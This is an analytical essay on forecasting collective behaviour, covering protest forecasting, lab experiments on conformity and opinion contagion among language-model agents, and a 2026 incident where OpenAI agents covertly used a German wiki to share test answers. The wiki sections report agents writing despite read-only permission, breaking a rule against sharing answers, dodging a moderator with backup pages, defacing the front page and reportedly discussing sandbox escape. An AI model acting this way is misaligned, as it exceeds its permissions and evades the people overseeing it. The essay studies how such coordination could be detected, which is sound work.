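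EMBERS could achieve much higher precision partly because it watched countries with hundreds of protests every month. Neither its figures nor those of Goldstone and colleagues' model would carry over to rare events without adjusting for how rare those events are. If 2% of countries are about to become unstable, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest, fewer than one in twelve of its warnings will be right. The same calculation applies to detectors for AI agents.

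A second sign can help a great deal. Suppose it is just as accurate and independent of the original sign, both among populations that are about to act and among those that are not. If the observer raises an alarm only when both signs appear, the results change as follows:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 80% |
| Both signs | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% | 64% |
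| Either sign | 9.6 | 96.5 | 9% | 96% |

Before any sign appears, the odds that a population is about to act are 1 to 99. Each sign appears in 80% of populations that are about to act and 5% of those that are not, so it is 16 times as likely in the first group. One sign therefore raises the odds to 16 to 99, and two raise them to 256 to 99.

Much of this gain disappears if the two signs tend to give false alarms together. If the second sign appears in half of the original sign's false alarms, instead of 5% of them, about 25 false alarms remain and precision is only about 21%. Bursts of exposure and growing activity at the periphery could easily give the same false alarms, because a football match or a celebrity's death might cause both. A sign from a different source, such as a march permit or a bus booking, would probably improve precision more than another measure of the same tweets.

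Low precision may be acceptable if checking takes little effort. Screening by one sign narrows 1,000 populations to about 58 while keeping eight of the ten that matter. An analyst could reasonably start by phoning all 58, but sending in the police on that basis would be a serious mistake.

### News records, platforms and people who adapt

MITRE could count only the protests that its chosen newspapers reported. If EMBERS correctly predicted a small strike that no newspaper covered, MITRE might have counted the alert as false. Since EMBERS also used news as input, some of its apparent skill may have been in predicting which protests newspapers would cover.

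This problem is worse in places that receive little attention. Nemkova found 0.29 English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in Myanmar, compared with 63.9 in Israel. Even the record of events is incomplete where journalists have poor access, so an observer may mistake missing reports for calm. The Bolivian study largely avoided this by using road records, but few kinds of protest leave such convenient official records.

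Forecasting systems also depend on how people write and where they publish. In Mexico, protesters chose 1 December 2014 because it was the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and tagged their messages "#1Dmx". EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest that day but could not read the date in the tag, which may help explain why it missed the individual cities and the size of the protest. In early 2015, its developers switched to new date-reading software and adapted the Spanish rules for Portuguese. The rules worked badly, and EMBERS failed to forecast how sharply protests in Brazil would grow that March. EMBERS could have failed in similar ways if Twitter or Facebook had restricted access to their data, or if users had moved elsewhere.

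The Mexican protesters were probably not trying to hide the date, but people who know they are being watched might move their planning to private groups or post false announcements. A call to protest that the authorities can't find is also harder for potential marchers to find, so small groups can adapt to being watched more easily than organisers who need a crowd of strangers.

Governments can also change the outcome by acting on a forecast. The four-year review suggests that officials might address a grievance in time for protesters to cancel, and that better information about citizens' feelings could encourage some dictatorships to accept a transition to democracy. It also acknowledges that governments could abuse such a system. A forecast that names a city and a date would be just as useful for arresting organisers. Either response could prevent the protest, and MITRE's method would then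 count a correct warning as a false alarm.

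## Experiments that measure how language-model agents follow one another

Researchers can directly measure how strongly language-model agents follow one another, whereas people who forecast unrest have to infer this about crowds from tweets and headlines. An experimenter tells a model that three of its peers accept something, records its answer, and then asks a fresh copy the same question but says that four peers accept it. Repeating this gives an *adoption curve*, the measured probability that an agent adopts a belief or action, given how many others have.

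Most of the agents in these experiments are simpler than the ones on the German wiki. They use no tools, answer one question at a time and remember little or nothing between questions.

### The adoption curve

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents to accept or reject claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. A model cannot look up the answer or object to such a claim on moral grounds, and the researchers could make a claim less plausible just by changing the number. In their standard instructions, they told the agent to act as a reasonable person who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false. They then told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and required a one-word reply, "adopt" or "decline". They read the probabilities of the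 two words directly from the model.

The probability of accepting rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted. Banerjee and Moghaddas defined the agent's threshold as the number of accepting peers at which this probability reaches one half. For Mistral 7B, one of the two small models they tested, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

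The source and the instructions mattered too. With the other model, Qwen2.5 3B, an agent needed three peers to convince it of a plausible claim if they were experts, but 9.4 if they were unreliable. Agents told to be credulous accepted claims after a single peer had, while agents told to be sceptical never did. Warning the agent of a heat wave or a cold snap made it much harder to convince that the temperature would be 22°C. These effects were roughly additive, and a formula that summed fixed effects for the claim, the source and the agent's personality explained 92% of the variation in thresholds for Qwen and 80% for Mistral.

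The S-shape is weaker evidence than it looks. As Fukushima (2026) points out in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, a language model choosing between two words gives each a score and turns the difference into a probability with an S-shaped function. The curve would therefore be an S even if each additional peer changed that difference by the same amount. The curve's position is more informative, but it depends on the instructions, and the standard ones told the agent to go along with its peers. A measured threshold therefore applies only to the model and instructions used to measure it, and an overseer who changes the instructions has to measure it again.

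### Thirty agents in a network

Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents in a network, made some of them believe a claim, and had the rest repeatedly decide whether to believe it as their neighbours changed their minds. Plausible claims spread to every agent, and implausible ones hardly spread. Under the same conditions, the same claim of intermediate plausibility sometimes spread through the group and sometimes died out.

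For these borderline cases, the claim spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another. It reached 67% of agents on average, against 43% in random networks with the same number of ties. Centola and Macy's theory of complex contagion predicts this difference, because a cluster lets an agent hear the same thing from several sources. The difference was smaller with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%).

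The researchers also tested whether agents would give up a belief by asking those that already held it whether to keep or abandon it. They gradually added permanent believers to the group, then gradually removed them. Establishing an implausible belief took considerable pressure from these believers, but once everyone held it, it persisted even after all of them were removed. This happened because agents were much more willing to keep a belief than to adopt it when the same number of peers held it. The difference was largest for the least plausible claims, so these were the hardest to establish but no easier to remove than the others.

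### The majority force

In a simpler experiment, described in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) had agents choose between two opinions that had no content, only meaningless names such as "k" and "z". Half the group started with each. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and their opinions, but not its own current opinion, and chose which opinion to support.

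Let *m* be the share of the group supporting k minus the share supporting z. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing k closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and the larger β is, the more reliably it sides with the majority.

Suppose 75% of the group supports k, so *m* is 0.5. If β is 2, the next agent has an 88% chance of choosing k, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 1, the chance is 73%, and the majority tends to shrink. A lasting majority therefore requires a β above 1.

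Unanimity requires a larger β, because an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β) even when all the others agree. If β is 2, this probability is 1.8%, so on average about one agent dissents at a time in a group of 50, and 18 do in a group of 1,000. The group is likely to reach full agreement only if the expected number of dissenters is below about one. For that, β must exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

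For most models, the majority force β also fell as the group grew, although larger groups needed a stronger one to reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement becomes practically unreachable at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The researchers compare these figures with the 200 or so people in the largest informal human groups, but that number concerns personal relationships, and agreeing on a letter is much easier.

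These models date from 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones generally had a stronger majority force, so the limits for current models may be much higher. The limits also apply only to unanimity. A thousand agents with a β of 2 will probably never all agree, but about 98% of them can still end up on the same side, which is more than enough for joint action.

### Groups that hold opinions their members would not choose

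Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran a similar experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to positions on immigration. They added one term to the formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *h* is the model's own bias, on the same scale as *m*. A bias of 0.2 toward an opinion has the same effect as a 60–40 majority for it.

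When groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved toward self-identification. When 70% started with "biological sex classification", the outcome varied between runs, and when 90% did, nearly every group stayed with it. But when the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model ended up with renewable energy from every starting split.

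The difference follows from the formula. A group can get stuck on the opinion its model disfavours only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough. The bias must be below about 0.27 at β = 2 and below about 0.43 at β = 3, so stronger conformity can hold a group in place against a stronger bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. The researchers tested the condition by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed there from those for which they recovered.

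The paper calls the stuck state "collective misalignment", defined as a departure from the opinion the group reaches from an even start. That opinion need not be the one people would want, and for some pairs, such as cats and dogs, there is no correct opinion to depart from.

They also tested the effect of a committed minority by adding 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The group switched to the stubborn agents' side on the gender question and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The 35 were a large minority, at 41% of the enlarged group, but the paper reports that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. A smaller minority might also succeed if it posted more often than everyone else, since agents respond to the opinions they see, not to the number of agents who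 hold them.

The ordinary agents had no memory and did not know their own previous opinions, so only the visible list preserved the new majority. Removing the agents that started a change may therefore not undo it. In this experiment, resetting the list to an even split would have undone the change, because groups that started there returned to the opinion the model favoured. Agents that remember their own answers may be less likely to change them. When Fukushima added a line to the prompt stating the agent's current answer, an agent's odds of choosing an answer were nearly seven times as high if it already held that answer.

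### Conventions between pairs of agents

Agents can also agree on a convention without ever seeing the whole group. In each round of the *naming game*, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, and both gain points if the words match or lose points if they differ. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that groups of language-model agents playing this game came to share one word, although they were rewarded only for matching their current partner. Groups could favour a particular word even when individual agents had no preference. A minority that stuck to a different word could also get the rest to adopt it.

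In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the same three researchers and a fourth varied the number of players. Flint previously published as Ashery. Players earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. There were only two words to choose from and each agent remembered its last five games, so an agent could have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated large groups by drawing choices from these probabilities instead of querying the model each time. In tests, the results closely matched those of groups that did query the model.

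The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that single agents showed, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where single agents had none. When asked to coordinate on "her" or "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

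This is possible because an agent's first choice shows only how it behaves with an empty memory. The agent may prefer the other option after a few mismatches, and most of the game takes place after the first choice. A simpler version of the game, in which each agent's bias never changes, failed to predict many of the results.

Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight preference for one word determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The exception was large groups of Llama agents, which often failed to agree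 on a word for two of the pairs.

Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more, so a test on a small group can wrongly predict what a larger group will prefer.

These findings seem to conflict with the majority-force experiments, in which larger groups found it harder to agree, but the two kinds of experiment differ in what each agent sees. In the majority-force experiments, an agent reads a list of everyone's opinions, and its tendency to follow the majority weakens as the group and the list grow. In the naming game, an agent sees one partner at a time, however large the group is. To predict the effect of adding agents, an overseer has to find out whether it changes what each agent reads.

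### Forecasting a group from tests on one agent

If adoption curves determine what groups do, an overseer might be able to forecast a group's behaviour without running it. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B. Each agent was instructed to maximize engagement. A few agents began by sharing a political post. Whenever more of the accounts an agent followed shared the post, the agent learned how many had done so and decided whether to share it too.

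Before forecasting, the researchers measured how a single agent responded to every combination of the number of accounts it followed, up to 155, and the number of those that had shared a post. They tested each combination 200 times, using about two million queries per post. An agent almost never shared a post when two of the ten accounts it followed had shared it. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

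| Accounts followed | Share of them needed for a 50% chance of sharing | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12 to 18 |

The ranges cover the four posts. Threshold models usually assume either a fixed share or a fixed number of contacts, but these agents fit neither assumption. When an agent had more contacts, it needed a smaller share of them but a larger number. The two assumptions gave opposite results in the earlier example of 1,000 and 5,000 identical agents, and the result for agents like these probably lies in between.

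The researchers also had to account for an agent getting a new chance to share a post each time another contact shares it. Suppose an agent shares a post with a probability of 10% when one contact has shared it, 20% when two have and 50% when three have. By the time three have, the chance that it has shared the post is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 64%. Baumann and Starnini show that such an agent behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random at the start. Identical copies of an agent can therefore switch at different times, like the people with different thresholds in Granovetter's model. The steeper the curve of probability against number of contacts, the more alike the copies' thresholds are. More capable models had steeper curves in the majority-force experiments.

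With the full measurements, the forecasts closely matched the simulations, including the share of agents that had to start sharing a post for it to take off. Two posts spread slightly earlier than forecast. Forecasts that used one average curve for all agents did much worse. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, they implied that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, when it actually took between 6% and 15% of agents. The average gave too much weight to the rare agents with many contacts, which share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have done so.

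The average curve could also underestimate how far a post would spread. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. In a sparse network, this post could spread from under 2% of agents to about 73%, which the average curve did not predict.

We can learn less from the successful forecasts than from the failures. A good match was to be expected because each agent had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect its decision. Forecasting agents with memories, different instructions or the ability to read each other's arguments would require many more measurements. The failures show that leaving out one detail can ruin the forecast even in this simple case. Banerjee and Moghaddas left out that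 detail when they described every neighbourhood to their agents as a number out of ten.

Fukushima took a greater risk of being wrong by writing down a forecast before running any groups. Groups of 32 agents judged whether claims about climate were true. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote a short message defending its current answer, read some of the others' messages and answered again. Fukushima first used 31,824 separate queries to measure how Llama 3.1 8B responded to different mixes of messages. Each message counted for less as the agent read more of them. Under both of the best-fitting formulas, ten unanimous messages had only two to three times the influence of one.

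From this, Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus could not last if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. The prediction failed. In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting mix, and only 28–45% of the time even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer.

Most of the error came from the wording of the claims. The forecast assumed that before reading any messages, an agent would choose the correct answer about 72% of the time, the average for the claims in the earlier tests. For the four claims in the group runs, the figure was 54% to 63%. With the correct figure for each claim, the same method reproduced the results, but Fukushima already knew the results by then. Eight rounds were also too few to test a prediction about where groups would eventually settle.

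The model also tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima negated the four false claims, so that agreeing became correct, the average share of agents with the right answer rose from 0–43% to 98–100%. A group that gets true statements right may therefore just be agreeing with them.

The method worked better on another model, Qwen3 8B. In 15 of 16 cases, it correctly identified whether the group would always end up right, always end up wrong, or end up either way depending on its starting mix. Where the starting mix mattered, the predicted tipping point was off by an average of four percentage points. Fukushima based these predictions only on single-agent tests but made the final calculations after the group runs. In single-agent tests, assertions did not sway Llama 3.3 70B detectably more than denials did, so the problem may be limited to some models.

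### Choosing a word and taking an action

In nearly all of these experiments, an agent chooses a word, an opinion or a post to share after learning from its prompt what its peers have done. The choice has no downside for the agent and breaks no rule. Agents may behave differently when an action has a downside or is forbidden. A model trained against such an action might refuse however many peers had taken it, as the sceptical agents refused to believe a weather forecast, or it might treat its peers' behaviour as evidence that the action was allowed. These adoption curves don't show which is more likely, just as people's posts about a protest in Spain did not show which of them would sleep in the square.

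In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), 16 agents searched a map for hidden points over 15 rounds. Each agent's only aim was to maximize its own total, and it could see where three neighbours had searched and how many points they had earned. The agents copied their neighbours' positions largely regardless of how many points those positions had earned.

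But some of the agents' similarity came from being the same model with the same instructions, rather than from copying. They tended to begin at the centre of the map, before any of them had seen another's choice. Telling them to pick their first position at random raised the group's earnings by more than three times the difference made by the choice of network. An observer could detect this common cause from the first round alone.

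### Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, the largest record of agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting in communities, commenting and voting. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by some 185,000 agents from the site's first eight months.

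In several ways, the agents' activity resembled that of people. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most got little attention, and the rate of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age. But upvotes increased more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets about six times as many. The researchers have not found the cause, though they ruled out several explanations, including a rise in downvotes, which made up 0.3% of votes.

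De Marzo and colleagues think that the human-like patterns arise because agents follow majorities and favour popular content. The laboratory results make this plausible, but the site can also rank posts by their votes. Popular posts would then be easier to find, and could attract more comments even from agents that ignored their popularity. The data also cannot provide an adoption curve, because they record which posts an agent answered but not which ones it read without answering.

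The number of independent agents is also unclear. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an account was acting on its own. If one person's agents had the same instructions, they could have behaved alike without influencing one another. Spam also inflated the comment counts. Fewer than 1% of posts held about half of the comments the researchers had stored, mostly repetitive text from a few automated accounts. The researchers removed these posts before their analysis, but an observer who only counted comments would have mistaken the activity of a few accounts for that of many.

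## The German wiki that AI agents used as a message board in 2026

DSEwiki was a dormant German wiki for software developers, unlike Moltbook, which exists so that agents can talk to one another. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents filled DSEwiki with notes, although they had permission only to read the web, not to write on it.

Their timed test made notes useful, because agents on later questions could help those still on earlier ones. The agents typically waited ten to ninety minutes between questions. In their study of copying on the wiki, De Marzo and colleagues use *cohort* to mean the agents that received the same task at about the same time. A typical name was in use for about two hours and appeared on around five edits. The pages lasted much longer, with a median of about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them.

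### Six weeks of activity

The first known trace is from 11 May, when agents posted test links on another wiki's practice page, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). On 24 May they began leaving lists of links on DSEwiki. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up.

Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They posted questions, answers and links to sources, and asked for answers they lacked. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that some tried to predict future questions or work out when their own sessions would end. Agents also defaced the wiki's front page, which the moderator restored at least nine times.

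By 19 June the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ", and one agent posted a notice telling others where to look if a page vanished. On 21 June somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a final burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

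The backup pages resemble the repairs that Bratman expects from people who share a plan. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, a statistical analysis of the wiki's records, also found 62 edits that recreated a page the moderator had deleted. They came from 53 names, less than 2% of the total. Some of those agents may have found no page for their task and created one without knowing one had existed before.

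The deletions probably did little to hold the agents back. Murtuza found that pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after deletion than in the week before, and took this as a sign that deleting pages discouraged further editing. But when the agents stopped on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted. Most deletions therefore came later, when activity was almost bound to fall anyway.

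### How many posts, and how many agents

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different things.

| Posts or edits | Names | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| about 18,000 | more than 3,700 | Agent posts on all the sites in the investigators' original report |
| about 17,000 | | DSEwiki alone |
| 14,591 | | Stored edits in the public dataset, which covers four wikis and includes edits by people |
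| 13,661 | 3,099 | The same dataset without three human accounts and edits that carry no name |
| 5,929 | 1,201 | Names that wrote at least once on a page about a test question |

The dataset leaves out posts on other sites, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because its largest wiki accounts for only 13,372 edits. The dataset also contains only edits that the wiki stored, so some of the rest may be posts that appeared in server logs but not in storage.

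De Marzo and colleagues based their main analysis on the 1,201 names in the last row. Many of the other names belonged to a swarm that spent the evening of 18 June saving links to a government dataset. Those agents had no rounds, no deadlines and no cohort to help, so not all of the 18,000 posts were help with the test.

None of these figures is a count of agents, either. An agent could change its name, and several could use the same generic one. Agents that only read the answers don't appear in the edits.

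### OpenAI's account and the dispute over disclosure

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until four outside researchers published their report on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that officials at the company had known for weeks, citing two people familiar with the matter (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The visits of 21 June suggest that somebody there knew by then. In a summary that Clark quotes in *Import AI 472* (2026), the researchers say the agents' activity "plummeted, likely due to OpenAI intervention". The evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders can see the visits and the stop in activity but not what happened inside the company in between.

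Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen an internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said the wiki was unrelated to the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and so did not belong in the report on that attack.

The day after publication, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It said that in the past it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, as a matter for research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed it the day after. It promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment.

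Critics did not accept this. Mowshowitz's main complaint in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) is that OpenAI left the wiki out of both its technical report of 26 August and its reply of 31 August to members of Congress, although one of their questions clearly covered it. Sydney Von Arx, one of the four researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is hard to assess, because if OpenAI knew by late June, it could have tightened its controls without telling anyone. Disclosure would then have mattered mainly by bringing outside pressure.

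No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, as Nolan explains in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. It is also uncertain which deadline applied, because the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' notes does not clearly fit either category, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

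### Three choices and a copying rule

An agent that reached the wiki had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents made all three decisions in much the same way, choosing each option with a probability close to that option's share of what they could see.

Finding the right page was difficult because the wiki had no index and 88% of its pages had no link from any other page. An agent could start a new page, guess a page's name, or use the list of recent edits, which the researchers call the *feed*. When agents added to an existing page for the first time, that page was in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to their share of those lines, with a fitted slope of 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportion and 0 would mean that the share made no difference.

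A page's visibility in the feed mattered much more than the number of authors who had already written on it. A page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one line and a similar number of past authors. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, having a few past authors roughly doubled the chance, but having more, up to 50, made no further difference.

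The researchers then simulated agents that open a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 in the feed. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted ten or more names, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. A few pages become crowded because every edit moves a page back to the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it.

This result may overstate copying. Members of a cohort worked on the same task at the same time, so the page for that task would fill the feed just when more agents were looking for it. An agent that searched only for its own topic would seem to be choosing pages in proportion to how often they appeared in the feed. This is Manski's reflection problem again, and the log alone isn't enough to solve it.

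#### Names

The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, such as "Open", "Research" and "Helper", but only 256 different ones. If "Scout" appeared in two of the last ten names, about two in ten newcomers used it too. In the simulation, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying one from the last 30 names and otherwise invents a new one.

The simulation produced 252 different pieces, almost the same as the real number. This match is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the 7% rate partly to match the real number, and 7% of 3 × 1,201 pieces is about 252 however the agents chose the others. The simulation also roughly reproduced how many agents used each piece, from the rarest to the most common, which is stronger evidence.

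The timing also supports copying. When the researchers used the last 30 names and the 30 before those to predict a newcomer's name, the recent names had a weight of 0.83 and the older ones 0.19. If the agents had followed fixed habits of their shared model, older names should have been about as informative as recent ones. Changes in the task could still explain some of the naming trends. For example, "OECD" became a common part of names on 20 June, and the OECD was also a source of test questions.

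#### Wording

To study wording, the researchers chose 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. They described the choice between forms A and B with this formula:

*P*(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the examples already on the page. μA is the probability that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μB is the probability that it writes B after seeing only A. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Suppose agents that see only "R4" write "#4" 4% of the time, and "R4" makes up 75% of the examples on a page. The probability that the next agent writes "R4" is then 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.75, or about 73%.

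μA and μB added up to 9% on average for terms invented on the wiki, and to 28% for typographic habits such as writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals. The total was higher for typographic habits because the model already had its own preferences and the page had less effect.

Agents also followed the page more than the feed. In 348 cases, most examples on the page used one form while most recent examples elsewhere used the other, and agents matched the page 72% of the time. As a result, the wiki never settled on a single style, though individual pages were fairly consistent.

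### How early writers can steer later ones

Anyone who writes on a page first, or while the agents are quiet, can influence every agent that arrives later, even without having access to the models or their instructions. De Marzo and colleagues consider this the most serious implication of their study.

Suppose the first three notes on a page use "R4" and 27 more agents add one note each. With the values above, the formula gives "R4" an average share of about 92% of the 30 notes. If the first three notes had used "#4" instead, the share of "R4" would be only about 10%. For a typographic habit with μA and μB both at 14%, the early notes matter less, and the form that came first ends up with about 77%.

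The researchers suggest that procedures and claims about the right answer would be easy to plant in the same way. Their data show only that agents copied forms of expression such as "R4", which is different from believing a false figure. A laboratory experiment in *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Copies of a model shared quiz answers on a wiki, where the experimenters also planted notes. Copies of the small model Qwen3-4B used a correct answer left by another copy 54% of the time. This rose to 75% when a planted note agreed with the answer and fell to 38% when one contradicted it.

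De Marzo and colleagues also caution that names do not correspond exactly to agents, although they think this would only make copying look weaker than it was. There is no log of what each agent read, so they can show that the visible text predicted what an agent wrote, but not that the agent read it.

### Does copying explain why the agents helped?

According to the study's title, copying explains the agents' collective behaviour, but its simulations begin with agents that have already decided to write, and each simulated agent makes as many edits as a real one did. The simulations can therefore show why notes collected on certain pages and looked alike, but not why the agents wrote any.

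Like the Moltbook data, the wiki's records can't provide an adoption curve, because they don't show which agents read the notes and wrote nothing. For the same reason, they don't show what caused the surge of 16 June. Agents may have started helping because they saw others do it, or OpenAI may have launched many more agents that day. The company could find out by checking what share of its agents wrote on the wiki each day.

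Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether agents would decide to help each other. Copies of one model took a four-question quiz at the same time, and each had notes containing two of the answers. In every round, half of the copies had the answer and half needed it. They could read and write on a shared wiki, but could open a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other participants were copies.

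In the opening round, copies had to decide whether to post before reading anything, so they had nobody to imitate, yet many still posted. Across all rounds, copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B that had an answer posted it 86–96% of the time, while copies of the larger Qwen3-32B did so only 3–7% of the time. The number of copies playing hardly affected these rates. For these models, the decision to help came mainly from the model and instructions that the copies shared.

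Gemma 3 27B behaved differently. Some copies received their first answer in the second round, after they had read a page. In two-copy games, those copies posted their answer 20% of the time. When the researchers instead showed them a page from a 64-copy game, full of other copies' notes, they posted 63% of the time. Examples can therefore encourage helping, but only one of the five models tested at every group size showed this effect.

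Success can also grow with group size even if no agent influences another. A copy that needs an answer has to guess the title that another copy used, and copies of one model tend to think of similar titles. If each copy with the answer has a 10% chance of having posted it under the title the reader tries, the chance that at least one of eight such copies has done so is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. On average across the five models, copies that lacked an answer got it from the wiki 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% in groups of 128. In groups of up to 16, predictions based on the behaviour of pairs were within about two percentage points of the actual rates, without assuming that copies imitated one another.

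The rule against sharing reduced the practice in 8 of 14 models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the missing answers this way 55% of the time without the rule and never with it. But copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 73% of the time with the rule, 11 percentage points more often than without it.

Tan and colleagues told their copies that a wiki existed, but the OpenAI agents found theirs without any mention of it in their instructions, as far as anyone outside the company knows. How they came to choose DSEwiki is still unknown. Willison suggests that they may have been in training, which could have taught later versions of the model where to look. That would be another common cause, and it would also mean that the agents were not starting entirely afresh each time.

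The investigators also describe an agent that gave up some of its performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. Copying may have shaped how the agent wrote the message, but doesn't obviously explain why it gave up performance to help. However, there is little sign that the agents thought of themselves as a group. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they used the word "swarm" in only three posts.

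### What observers could have noticed

The earliest warning was the new activity on DSEwiki. People had barely touched the site for years, so even a small burst stood out. The moderator noticed nine days after the first lists of links appeared and two weeks before the surge. But ordinary spammers also target neglected wikis, so the burst showed that something automated had arrived, though it didn't show that agents would soon be coordinating.

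On 16 June, 505 new names appeared. The joint activity was already under way, so noticing them could have helped someone limit it but not prevent it. About half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, and many contained the same few pieces.

Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, so the names alone were weak evidence. The network addresses were further evidence, because 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use Azure too, but the names and addresses come from different sources, so they are more convincing together. The moderator could see the names, and somebody with access to the server logs could have compared them with the addresses in June and contacted OpenAI.

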